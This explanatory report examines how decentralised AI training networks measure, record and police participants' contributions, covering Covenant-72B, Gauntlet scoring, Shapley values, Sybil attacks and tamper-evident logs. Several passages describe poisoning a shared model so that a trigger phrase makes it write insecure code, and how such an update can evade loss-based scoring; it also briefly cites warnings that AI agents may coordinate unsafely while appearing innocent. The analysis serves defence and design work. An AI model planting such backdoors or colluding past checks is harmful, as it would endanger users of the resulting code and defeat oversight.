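# Recording contributions, throttling suspects and penalising coercion in decentralised AI training networks

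## How decentralised training works and how participants can abuse it

A decentralised training network is a group of independently owned computers that train one AI model together over the internet. The participants may be firms with racks of datacentre processors, university groups or individuals with a gaming computer, and in the most open networks they are anonymous. Large models normally come from a single company, which fills a building with identical processors, connects them with very fast links and controls every machine. The builders of decentralised networks hope to use hardware that would otherwise stand idle, and to let people without a datacentre help make large models and perhaps share in owning them.

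Open membership exposes a training network to abuse that the owner of a datacentre hardly faces. A participant may fake its work, copy someone else's, deliberately damage the model or put pressure on others, and it may do so under a name it can drop the next day. Holding participants to account therefore requires measuring what each one contributed, keeping records that reveal any later alteration, checking whether the work was real, restricting suspects and penalising offenders.

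These networks are still small. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest finished runs used about a thousandth of the computing behind the leading models of the time. However, the computing used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. The Decentralization Research Center's *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (October 2026) still listed frontier-scale training among the concentrated parts of the industry. Epoch AI points out that many proposals for regulating AI rely on this concentration, because governments can monitor a few large datacentres far more easily than thousands of scattered machines. If large runs moved onto the open internet, the networks' own rules might be among the few controls left.

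### One training round

A language model predicts the next piece of a text using a long list of numbers called parameters. In each training step, a computer compares the model's predictions with real text, measures the error (the loss), works out which direction to move each parameter to reduce the loss (the gradient), and moves it slightly that way. Processors in a datacentre exchange gradients after every step. This would be far too slow over home connections. Epoch AI calculated that training a model with 671 billion parameters this way would take about 5,000 years at an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Decentralised networks therefore let each participant take many steps alone and send only the total change in the parameters, called the pseudo-gradient.

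Covenant-72B, which the company Covenant AI released in March 2026, is a good example to follow through. It has 72 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The run took place on Bittensor, a blockchain network whose sub-networks, or subnets, pay participants in tokens for AI work. According to Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, a round went like this:

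1. Every participant starts from the same parameters, θ, and from a portion of text that the network has assigned to it.
2. It trains alone for 20 minutes, taking 30 steps. Each step covers 192 passages of 2,048 tokens, which makes about 11.8 million tokens per participant per round.
3. It subtracts its new parameters, θᵣ, from the old ones. The result, Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ, is its pseudo-gradient.
4. It compresses the pseudo-gradient and uploads it to cloud storage that all the others can read.
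5. A validator, meaning a party that checks or scores the work of participants, ranks the uploads with a scoring system called Gauntlet and selects at most 20 of them.
6. Every participant downloads the selected files, averages them, and computes the new shared model as θ − α × (average of the Δᵣ).

For most of the run, α was 1, so the new model was the average of the models that the selected participants trained, apart from compression and some rescaling.

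Compression makes the scheme practical. In each block of 4,096 values, a participant sends only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. It stores what it left out and adds most of it to the next round's pseudo-gradient, so small changes are delayed rather than lost. The participant therefore sends 14 bits for every 64 values in the block, which would take 2,048 bits at full precision. This makes an upload 146 times smaller, reducing it from roughly 288 gigabytes to about 2. The exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the machines spent about 94.5% of their time training.

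This design helps with accountability because anyone can repeat the last step. Everyone can read the selected files, and averaging them is simple arithmetic, so every honest participant should arrive at the same model. The weak spot is the 20 minutes of training, which happens on a machine that only its owner controls. Other participants see only the file it produces.

### Open entry, and what came of it

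Covenant-72B was permissionless, so anyone could join without approval. Earlier runs of comparable ambition were whitelisted, meaning an organiser admitted each participant. These runs included INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from the company Nous Research. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and was trained on up to 14 machines at a time across three continents (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*).

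Participants needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts the rent for such a machine at about $50 an hour and objects that almost nobody can take part on those terms. Cruz works on a competing system, but the price did limit how open the run was. On average, 24.4 participants submitted work in each round and 16.9 had it accepted. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 distinct registrations over the whole run and treat this as a lower bound on the number of participants, since a registration can change hands. But one owner may hold several registrations, so the number of separate people or firms could be smaller than 70.

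The models achieved the following accuracy, in per cent, on tests that gave them no worked examples. Llama 2 70B is a 2023 model that Meta trained in its own datacentres.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Psyche Consilience | Covenant-72B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 2 trillion |
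| Entry | Whitelisted | Whitelisted | Open | Single company |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday inference) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 80.4 |

MMLU offers four answers to each question, so 24.2 is no better than guessing. The comparison is loose because the models differ in size and training text, the Consilience figure comes from an early version of a project still under way, and Covenant-72B had a final phase of training on selected higher-quality data. It does establish that a run can admit strangers and still produce a sound model. The scores do not measure how many of those strangers tried to cheat. The model itself was not remarkable for its date. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Import AI, compared it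 to what people were using in 2023 or 2024 and found it interesting for how it was made.

### Splitting the text or splitting the model

Covenant-72B used data parallelism, in which every participant holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on different text. The model must therefore fit on the smallest machine the network accepts, which is why each participant needed eight processors.

Pipeline parallelism removes that limit by splitting the model between participants. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and each participant holds only a few consecutive layers, called a stage. The first stage passes its intermediate results (activations) to the second, and so on until the last stage produces a prediction and a loss. Gradients then travel back along the same chain. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Agora* to train Pluralis-8B, a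 model with 8.6 billion parameters split into seven stages. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained it on 500 billion tokens. Several machines held each stage and regularly averaged a small part of their parameters. Lightweight coordinating programs called trainers chose a route through the stages for each batch of text.

A dishonest participant can do different damage in the two designs. Under data parallelism, its pseudo-gradient affects every parameter. But averaging dilutes each pseudo-gradient, to one-twentieth when there are 20, and Covenant's software also rescaled each one against the median size so that no participant could dominate the average by submitting very large values. Anyone with a full copy of the model can also apply a pseudo-gradient and check whether the loss falls. The remaining danger is that a participant pushes the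 model slightly in the same direction over thousands of rounds.

Under pipeline parallelism, a participant holds only its own layers but can disrupt training in the others. False activations spoil the work of every later stage on that batch, and false gradients corrupt the updates at every earlier stage. A checker that holds only one stage cannot measure the loss without the rest of the pipeline. It also has far more to check, because participants send results with every batch rather than once every 20 minutes. A dishonest trainer could also feed in the wrong text or route work around honest machines.

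Experience suggests that these worries are not just theoretical. Cruz recounts that IOTA, a pipeline-parallel system on another Bittensor subnet, opened to anyone in June 2025 with a planned 15-billion-parameter model in five stages, and collapsed almost at once under overload and adversarial attacks. Cruz does not separate the two causes. The team switched to a model a tenth of the size for most of a year. The Agora run stayed up, with some gatekeeping. Avraham and colleagues call it permissionless, but a single component, the Authorizer, admitted every machine, verified its software and assigned it to a stage.

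Splitting the model helps its owners because no participant can easily take all of it. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) argues that contributors cannot recover their costs from a model that every one of them can copy. It also warns that a determined attacker may leave and rejoin at different stages, collecting the model piece by piece.

Orion-100B has surpassed Covenant-72B in parameters since March 2026, but Covenant-72B appears to remain the largest open-entry run with shared training rounds. Cruz's team used IOTA to train Orion-100B, which has 100 billion parameters, on 48 rented processors, but stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, and has yet to open such a run to outsiders. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), Orion took about 700 times less computing than Covenant-72B, and Pluralis-8B about 18 times less. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3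 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), an article from a seller of blockchain services, announced a far larger attempt for May 2026 on Covenant's old subnet, by then under new management. In August the subnet instead published Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, which has 8.6 billion parameters and scored 75.3 on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B. It was trained without shared rounds. Participants trained rival versions of the current best model however they liked, and a challenger replaced it after showing a statistically solid drop in loss, so the contest rewarded results without recording the work behind them.

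### The kinds of abuse

Six kinds of abuse come up again and again in these networks, and each is easiest to grasp from an imagined case.

- Free-riding is taking the rewards or the trained model without doing the work. A participant skips the training and uploads small random numbers.
- Copying is passing off another's work as one's own. A participant downloads a rival's pseudo-gradient, adds a little noise and submits it.
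- Poisoning is spoiling the model on purpose. A participant trains on text that teaches the model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears.
- In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many participants. An operator registers ten identities and draws ten rewards for one machine's work.
- Capture of voting weight is gaining control over the network's decisions. A group buys enough tokens to decide whose scores count, and then scores its own machines highly.
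- Coercion is getting another participant to act against its interest by threatening to make it worse off than it is entitled to be. A validator threatens to mark honest work as worthless unless the participant hands over half its reward.

Free-riding, copying and poisoning leave traces in the submitted files, at least in principle. Coercion may leave none there, because the threatened participant may do the work and submit the file flawlessly, with the wrongdoing confined to a private message and a payment. Reward rules can also encourage conduct that nobody thought to forbid. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), the technical primer for Cruz's system, says that the winner-takes-all rewards of an earlier scheme led participants to hoard their models.

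In April 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor in a public dispute over alleged coercion. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending token payments to the company's subnets, stripping it of control over its community channels and timing large token sales to put economic pressure on it. Dare also alleged that Steeves in effect controlled the three-person group that approves network upgrades. Steeves denied having the power to suspend payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. A complete record of payments might settle that point, but the charge of coercion depends on whether the company was entitled to the payments, which the record would not settle.

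The idea of answering such conduct with a combination of tamper-evident contribution records, throttling of suspicious participants and penalties for coercion comes from *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025). It appears in a single sentence in the section on exploitation, which roughly means one agent gaining by taking unfair advantage of another. The paper is about networks of AI agents that make their own decisions and may hold private information and pursue competing goals. The people and firms in a training network may also have private information and competing goals, so the proposal applies to them fairly well. The paper also warns that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system, and that their coordination may look exactly like innocent interaction even to an observer who can read every message. The same warning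 applies to training networks, where two participants could each pass every test and still be working together.

### Hashes, signatures, commitments, ledgers and stake

Almost every design for accountability in these networks uses the same few tools.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, even a tiny change gives a completely different one, and with a secure function nobody can feasibly construct two files that share a hash. A 2-gigabyte pseudo-gradient can therefore be identified by a 32-byte hash. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash and check that it matches the original.

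A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message. The signature does not reveal who the holder is, and a stolen or sold key still produces valid signatures.

A commitment is a fingerprint of data, published before the data are revealed, and is a natural defence against copying. All participants first publish hashes of their pseudo-gradients, and release the files only after the deadline. BlockEden.xyz (2026) reports that Covenant's subnet uses a "commit-reveal" procedure of this sort, along with precise timestamps. If the hash covers only the file, a cheat can republish a rival's hash as its own and then republish the file once the rival reveals it. Including the participant's identity in the hash prevents this. If the data are easy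 to guess, the hash should also include a secret random number. Otherwise, for example, anybody can discover a validator's whole-number score between 0 and 100 by hashing all 101 possibilities.

A ledger is an ordered record of signed entries, and several parties hold copies of it. Often each entry contains the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link and the other holders can notice the change. A blockchain is a ledger with a procedure that lets parties who do not trust one another agree on the next entry. Large files usually stay outside the blockchain. Covenant's participants, for example, kept their pseudo-gradients in ordinary cloud storage and used the blockchain for coordination.

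Stake is a deposit that a participant or validator puts at risk, and slashing takes away part or all of it as a penalty. In some networks, stake also carries votes. On Bittensor, token holders who stake in a subnet steer a larger share of newly issued tokens towards it (BlockEden.xyz, 2025). A large holder in such a network has more to lose by cheating, but also more say over how the network distributes its rewards.

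### Four separate questions

None of these tools proves that anyone trained a model. It helps to separate four questions: what a participant did, who the participant was, whether the work was honest, and what should happen if it was not.

Suppose a network receives two nearly identical pseudo-gradients in one round. Hashes and timestamps on a ledger can show what each party submitted and in which order, and signatures can show which keys submitted them. These records don't show whether both keys belong to one owner, or whether the earlier file came from real training, since its author may have copied it from a third party or invented the numbers. Checking whether it came from real training requires testing the file against the model or repeating part of the computation.

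Even firm proof of copying does not determine the penalty, and the evidence is often weaker. Avraham and colleagues counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures during the 40 days of the Pluralis-8B run. A machine that stops responding mid-round may belong to a free-rider or to someone whose home connection failed, and a rule that took a deposit for every disappearance would fine both.

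## What counts as a contribution and how it is measured

Designers of networks that pay participants have tried measuring four kinds of contribution: the computing a participant did, the prescribed steps it completed, the improvement it made to the model, and the value it added to everyone else's work. The choice matters because some participants will find ways to produce more of whatever is measured, whether or not the model gets better.

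### Four definitions

The simplest measure is computing time. The network pays for each hour a processor runs, much as a cloud company charges for it. But the validator may have to rely on the hours a participant reports, and Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024) point out in *ACE* that paying on self-reported figures invites false reports. Even accurately reported hours can be useless, for example if the participant was training an outdated copy of the model.

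Paying for prescribed steps deals with part of this. The organiser writes a recipe that fixes the text, the settings and the number of steps, and a participant earns a fixed amount for each step it carries out correctly. A validator can rerun a sample of the steps and compare the results.

In a network that pays for improvement, the validator measures the model's loss before and after applying a participant's pseudo-gradient and pays according to the drop. The payment does not depend on how the participant produced the pseudo-gradient.

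An improvement may be worth little if everybody else made the same one. Marginal value takes account of this. Write v(S) for the value of the combined work of a group S, such as the drop in loss after averaging the group's pseudo-gradients. If N is the set of all n participants, the leave-one-out value of participant i is

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, also considers smaller groups. Imagine the participants joining one at a time in random order, with each one receiving credit for the gain at the moment it joins. The Shapley value is a participant's average credit over all possible orders:

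φ(i) = sum over every group S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of members in S, and the fraction is the chance that exactly those members join before i. This is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total value, interchangeable participants get equal shares, a participant that never adds anything gets zero, and shares from separate tasks can be added together. Ghorbani and Zou (2019) applied the idea to machine learning in *What is your data worth?* as a way of paying people for their data.

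The number of groups doubles with each extra participant, so with 20 participants a validator would have to build and test 1,048,576 models in every round. Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate the value from a sample of random orders, and stop working through an order once further additions hardly change the result. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses 64 random orders. For 20 participants, that would mean up to 1,280 tests a round, 64 times as many as testing each participant once. These tests measure the value of a pseudo-gradient only within its own round. Finding out how the finished model would have turned out without a participant would require training it again.

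The results also depend on choices unrelated to the participants. *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning* (2024) examined federated learning, in which organisations or devices train a shared model without handing over their data. It found that Shapley values computed round by round changed considerably with the rule for combining updates, although most of the rules produced about equally accurate models. *FedRandom* (2026) proposes averaging the values over several rules, assuming each gives a noisy estimate of one true contribution. If no true value exists, the average is just another convention, and a participant who loses money under it could reasonably ask for a different one.

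### A copier, an improver and an unlucky participant

Three hypothetical participants illustrate the differences. The first copies another participant's pseudo-gradient. The second finds a better way to train than the official recipe. The third does all its work honestly, but its pseudo-gradient happens to raise the loss.

| The network pays for | Copier | Improver | Honest participant whose update raises the loss |
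|---|---|---|---|
| Computing spent | Full pay if it can fake the hours | Less pay if its method saves computing | Full pay |
| Prescribed steps | No pay if the check works | No extra pay, and may fail the check | Full pay |
| Improvement in the model | Full pay | Extra pay | No pay or a penalty |
| Leave-one-out value | Little or nothing, and the same for its victim | Extra pay, unless others make the same improvement | Usually a penalty |
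| Shapley value | The same share as its victim | Extra pay, which shrinks if others make the same improvement | Often a low or negative share |

An example explains the entries for the copier. Suppose A's and B's pseudo-gradients would each reduce the loss by 6 points alone, but by only 10 together because they overlap. The Shapley value gives A and B 5 points each. Now C uploads a copy of B's file, which adds nothing to any group that already has B's. The leave-one-out values are 4 for A and zero for both B and C, because the network could drop either copy without reducing the total improvement. The Shapley values are 4.67 for A and 2.67 each for B and C. C therefore gets 2.67 points for no work, most of them from B's share. If C is secretly B's second identity, B's owner collects 5.33 points instead of 5, so this small Sybil attack is profitable.

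*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) proves that identical contributions get equal Shapley shares in a different setting, where a language model makes several attempts at one problem. The paper treats the equal split as fair, which is right in that setting because each attempt found the solution. In a training network, one of the identical files may have been stolen, and the formula does not account for who had it first.

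Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, give a small demonstration with a classifier that labels a point from its neighbours. When they duplicated every item in the training data, all the leave-one-out values fell to zero, while most of the nonzero Shapley values stayed nonzero. But when they added randomly labelled junk, the original data lost over 25% of its total Shapley value to the junk. They prefer the Banzhaf value, which weights every group equally, whereas the Shapley value gives more weight to very small and very large groups. In their example, the junk's Banzhaf value was zero. The Banzhaf value would not stop a copier, however, as it comes to 4.5, 2.5 and 2.5 in the case of A, B and C.

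The best argument for measuring results is the case of a participant who makes training more efficient. If the participant finds settings that achieve the same drop in loss with half the computing, payment by the hour halves its income, and a validator repeating the official steps would get numbers that don't match the participant's.

The best argument against measuring results, or at least against measuring them only once, is that a participant can score badly through bad luck. A pseudo-gradient can look harmful because the validator tested it on a small, unrepresentative sample of text, or because the participant's own data are unusual. Ghorbani and Zou computed Shapley values for 22 British health centres whose patient records trained a model to predict colon cancer, and the Nottingham centre's value was clearly negative. They suspected a difference in its patients. Age was the strongest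 predictor in the population as a whole, but in Nottingham the people who later developed the disease were not significantly older than the others. Nothing suggested that the centre had done anything wrong, but a rule that treated a negative contribution as misconduct would have punished it.

### How Gauntlet scores a participant

Gauntlet, the scoring system behind Covenant-72B, pays participants mainly for improving the model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, who designed it, argue in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) that earlier verification methods only check whether someone ran an exact prescribed computation. Those methods therefore make no allowance for a participant who does better, for instance by training on more text than required.

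The validator begins with a few randomly chosen participants. It takes the current model θ, a participant's pseudo-gradient Δ and a random sample D of the training text, and calculates

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

where L is the loss. If the loss is 3.000 before the update and 2.996 after it, the score is 0.004. A harmful update gives a negative score. The factor β sets how far the validator moves the model for the test. Lidin and colleagues make it smaller than the step the network really takes, because one participant's pseudo-gradient is noisier than an average of many, and large test steps produced more negative scores and less consistent rankings.

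Even so, the same participant using the same method could get very different raw scores in neighbouring rounds. Within a single round, the order of the participants matched the quality of their work fairly well. The validator therefore keeps only the order and passes it to OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. OpenSkill treats the tested participants as players in a match, raising the ratings of those who finished high and lowering the rest. A participant can build up a rating this way even if it takes part only occasionally.

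*Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) finds that common measures of contribution ignore timing. The same computing may reduce the loss a great deal at a critical stage and hardly at all once the model has levelled off. Ranking also avoids this problem, because participants in a Gauntlet match all face the same model, so a period when the model improves slowly doesn't count against any of them. However, a round in which everyone's work was nearly worthless pays out as much as a good one.

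A copier would still do well in this ranking, since a stolen pseudo-gradient reduces the loss as much as the original. To catch copying, the network assigns each participant its own portion of text for the round. The validator calculates the LossScore on a sample of that portion and again on random text. Training usually helps most on the text the model has just seen, so an honest participant should score higher on its own portion. The validator records +1 if it does and −1 if it does not, and keeps a running average, μ:

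new μ = γ × old μ + (1 − γ) × (+1 or −1)

with γ between 0 and 1. A participant who passes 80% of these comparisons will end up with a μ of around 0.6. A copier should pass about half of them by luck and end up near zero. In Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues gave a negative score to anyone whose update helped more on random text. Portions could overlap in that run, which would blur the test whenever a copier and its victim shared some text. The test also records only which score was higher. A good μ is evidence that the participant trained on its own text to some extent, but not that it did all the work behind the file.

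Testing the loss takes a lot of computation, so the validator runs lighter checks on a larger set of participants. It checks that each participant's file arrived within the permitted time and has the right format. It also checks that the participant is training the current model, by asking for two values from each of the model's tables of parameters and comparing them with its own. In the first large run, every shared update moved each parameter up or down by the same fixed amount, α, so the average difference divided by α gives roughly the number of updates that separate the participant's model from the validator's. The limit was three updates.

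Failing any of these checks multiplies a participant's μ by 0.75. One failure removes a quarter of μ, which an honest participant can soon regain. Eight failures leave about 10% of it (0.75⁸) if no new comparison changes μ in between. Under the formula as published, multiplying a negative μ by 0.75 brings it closer to zero, so, oddly, a participant already failing the copying test would gain slightly by also missing a deadline.

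The final score is μ times the OpenSkill rating. To turn scores into payments, the validator subtracts the lowest score from everyone's, squares the results and pays in proportion to the squares. With scores of 2, 5 and 8, the differences are 0, 3 and 6, the squares are 0, 9 and 36, and the payments are 0%, 20% and 80%. Without squaring, the two paid participants would have received 33% and 67%.

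A separate rule determines each participant's influence on the model. Only the participants with the highest scores contribute to the average, and they all contribute equally. In the first large run there were 15 of them, chosen by the validator with the most stake. Two participants can therefore have equal influence on the model even if one earns four times as much as the other.

### The evidence for Gauntlet

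Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds, and anyone could join. The validators could test the loss of 5 participants per round. Each round averaged contributions from 15 participants, so a participant was tested at most about once every three rounds on average. The standard software processed about 400,000 tokens per participant per round, but rounds were long enough for a good processor to handle more.

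For comparison, the team trained the same kind of model conventionally, with 15 machines and 400,000 tokens each. The open run learned faster in the first half, which the team takes as a sign that the rewards had led participants to process more text or tune their settings. By the end, the two models performed about equally. The open one scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, 71.4% on PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and 59.2% on the easier ARC questions, while the conventional one scored 51.0%, 71.9% and 58.9%.

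This shows that a model can learn well while strangers compete for payment, but it is weaker evidence about the scoring. Nobody controlled how much text the participants used, and the team could only estimate the total at between 100 and 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the comparison run. There was also no open run without Gauntlet, which would have shown how much damage the scoring prevented.

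The simulations were better controlled but had only three participants: one used the default 400,000 tokens a round, one used 800,000, and one paused for three rounds and then continued from an outdated model. The raw loss scores varied a lot from round to round, but the ratings soon separated the three, with the 800,000-token participant on top and the outdated one falling behind. This supports using ratings to tell good work from poor work. But none of the participants tried to cheat, so the simulations don't test how well the system withstands someone who has studied the formula.

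### IOTA pays for work done

Macrocosmos took the opposite approach with IOTA, its pipeline-parallel system. According to *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, a participant earned a fixed amount for each backward pass that a validator had confirmed, meaning each batch for which the participant had computed the gradients correctly and sent them back along the chain. Each score counted for a set period and then dropped to zero. A validator secretly tracked one participant at a time and repeated its work. This took up to an hour per participant, according to *Subnet 9 Validating*, a Macrocosmos guide from the time of the launch.

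This treats the unlucky participant well, since it earns the same whether or not its batches happened to help, but the improver gets nothing for its idea. The primer acknowledges that participants have no room to innovate with the algorithm, because a validator can repeat a calculation only if everyone does it the same way. Paying for improvement would also be hard in a pipeline, because the loss depends on every machine along the route.

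Macrocosmos proposed a method called CLASP for estimating the effects of individual machines. The coordinating server sends batches along random routes and records each route with its loss. A validator then averages the losses of the batches that passed through each machine and investigates machines with unusually high averages. The primer likens this to Shapley values because it compares many combinations of participants, but it is much closer to checking which machines were present when losses were high.

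The company tested CLASP in a simplified simulation of five stages with five machines each. Normal batches had a loss of about 4.5, and any route through a bad machine raised it by 10%. The bad machines stood out clearly. Good machines in the same stage as a bad one looked better than good machines elsewhere, because each batch visits only one machine per stage, so a batch that visits the good machine avoids the bad one. With a single bad machine, its own average loss would be 4.95, good machines in its stage would average 4.50 and those elsewhere about 4.59. The simulation assumed the 10% effect, so it could not show whether real cheating raises the loss enough to be so visible. It also left out participants who coordinate across stages. CLASP was not part of the system at launch.

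IOTA has since moved away from simply counting backward passes. Macrocosmos' *Scoring, Rewards & Kicking*, a more recent guide, describes scores based on the activations that participants produce on the forward pass. Validators check whether these are consistent over time, agree with those of other machines in the same stage, have the structure that real training produces, and show no signs of faking. A participant's share of a run's rewards is its score over roughly the past day divided by everyone's total. The operator can also apply a multiplier to an individual participant. Agreement with others is an easily checked sign of honest work, but it can still put a participant who improves on the others' work at a disadvantage, and it is only reliable while most of the machines in a stage are honest.

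### One identity or ten

Gauntlet's squared scores are meant to discourage Sybil attacks. Lidin and colleagues say that someone with ten processors should use them to produce one excellent pseudo-gradient rather than register ten weak participants. Whether this works depends on how quickly a participant's score grows with computing power.

Suppose the score equals computing to the power a, and payment points equal the score to the power c. A participant with k units of computing gets k^(a × c) points. If it splits into k identities with one unit each, every identity gets 1 point, for a total of k. Splitting therefore pays when a × c is below 1. With ten units and Gauntlet's c = 2:

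| How the score grows | One participant with ten units | Ten identities with one unit each |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to computing (a = 1) | 100 points | 10 points |
| With its square root (a = 0.5) | 10 points | 10 points |
| More slowly (a = 0.3) | 4 points | 10 points |

If everyone else holds 100 points in total, staying whole in the first case earns 50% of the rewards and splitting earns 9%. In the last case, splitting is better. A value of a below 1 is quite plausible, because extra text in a single round usually brings diminishing returns.

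Rules that discourage splitting can encourage merging. In the first row, ten strangers with one unit each could raise their total from 10 points to 100 by registering as one participant. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) works out the theory for blockchains such as Bitcoin, which reward computing directly. Paying in proportion to the square of computing removes the gain from splitting but creates one from merging, and paying in proportion to the square root does the reverse. If participants care only about their average income, plain proportional payment is the only rule that pays out the full reward, treats everyone alike and removes both gains. IOTA's payment per pass is proportional in this way. Squaring scores reduces the number of fake participants but creates some pressure towards large ones.

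Gauntlet's ratings need not follow such a power law, because they depend on the order in which participants finish. A participant that wins every match by a tiny margin can get a far higher rating than its rivals, and doubling its computing might then add little. Subtracting the lowest score further changes how scores vary with computing. The three simulated participants are too few to estimate this relationship, so whether the design achieves its aim of making splitting unprofitable is unproven.

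An owner might also split into several identities to gain influence over the model. The top 15 have equal influence, so an owner with ten identities on the list would supply two-thirds of the average. Someone who wants to poison the model might accept that influence even if splitting reduced their pay.

### Optimising the score instead of the model

Gauntlet rewards an immediate drop in loss, but the network is meant to produce a good final model. Smaller training steps often lower the loss immediately, although larger steps may lead to a better model later. Lidin and colleagues mention tuning for immediate improvement as a possible reason for the fast first half of their run, and count it as a success of the incentives. The final results were similar, so it is unclear whether the tuning had any lasting benefit.

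A low loss on ordinary text is also weak evidence of how the model behaves in rare cases. The trigger phrase from the earlier poisoning example hardly ever appears in a random test sample, so a pseudo-gradient that plants the trigger can still reduce the average loss. Whoever submitted it would be rewarded for improving the model while poisoning it.

In federated learning, Xu and colleagues showed that participants with poor data could make their work look valuable under five measures of contribution, and none of the six defences tested was adequate. The shared models stayed accurate, so the harm fell mainly on the other participants, who lost part of their rewards. The experiments used small image models and did not test Gauntlet, but they suggest that an accurate model does not guarantee a fair distribution of rewards.

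Contests on Bittensor have had similar trouble with real money at stake. TAO Daily, a news site that covers the network, reports in *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap* that participants "broke" the first version of Covenant's Crusades contest within a day, and that the company launched a new version straight away. According to the site's *From Exploits to Excellence*, some participants in contests run by another project, Gradients, found the test data and trained on them, while others copied the leaders. The organisers responded by adding artificial test data and disqualifying anyone who did suspiciously badly on them. Gauntlet's random samples make it harder to prepare for a particular test, but its scoring rules are public and participants have good reason to study them.

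A good score may not determine what a participant earns. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) examined nearly two years of data from all of Bittensor's active subnets and found that stake strongly predicted earnings, while performance was only weakly linked to them. The data cover many kinds of AI work and include validators, whose role depends on stake, so they can't be used to judge Gauntlet specifically. But where earnings follow stake this closely, participants may be able to increase their earnings more reliably by buying tokens than by training the model better.

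## Tamper-evident records: what they prove and what they leave out

A participant that disputes its pay needs a record of what it submitted, when it submitted it and how a validator scored it. The validator may keep that record itself, so the participant also needs the record to be tamper-evident, meaning that any later change can be detected.

A tamper-evident record is not necessarily tamper-proof, transparent or true. Whoever holds the only copy can still destroy it. A company can keep a tamper-evident log that only its auditors may read. If a participant signs a statement that it trained for 20 minutes when it trained for two, the log will preserve the false statement.

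Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, designed a log that people can use without trusting its operator. They consider it impractical to stop an operator from destroying or altering records in its own custody, so they try to make tampering detectable. They point out that an operator who knows that nobody will ever check an entry can change it without risk. However good its cryptography, a log is therefore tamper-evident only if auditors check it.

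### Hash chains and Merkle trees

The simplest protection is for each participant to sign its own entries. The operator cannot forge the signatures, so it cannot change what a participant wrote. But it can still delete or rearrange entries, and the remaining signatures will all be valid.

A hash chain, the linking of entries that many ledgers use, makes this detectable. Whenever the operator adds an entry X, it computes a new fingerprint of the whole log from the previous one, then signs and publishes it:

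new fingerprint = H(old fingerprint, X)

Here H is the hash function. Anyone who kept a later fingerprint can tell if entry 5 has changed or disappeared.

Checking a hash chain is expensive, because a reader who wants to confirm that an old entry is still there has to work through everything that came after it. For a log with 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach put the proof for one randomly chosen entry at about 800 megabytes. Their own design needed about 3 kilobytes. It uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs instead of one after another. With eight uploads in the log, the tree looks like this:

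```
                  root
             /            \
         h1234            h5678
        /     \          /     \
      h12     h34      h56     h78
     /  \    /  \     /  \    /  \
    h1  h2  h3  h4   h5  h6  h7  h8
```

The bottom row contains the hashes of the eight entries. Each higher hash is computed from the two directly below it, so h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 combined. The operator signs and publishes only the root.

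Participant 3 can now check that its upload is in the log without seeing anyone else's. The operator sends it an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The participant computes h3 from its own entry, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678. If the result equals the published root, the entry is in the log. To fake a proof, the operator would have to find two different inputs with the same hash.

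Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. Proving that one entry is in a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. At Covenant-72B's rate of about 24 uploads every 21 minutes, a network would need almost 21 months to log that many entries. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on a single processor core, so speed is no obstacle either.

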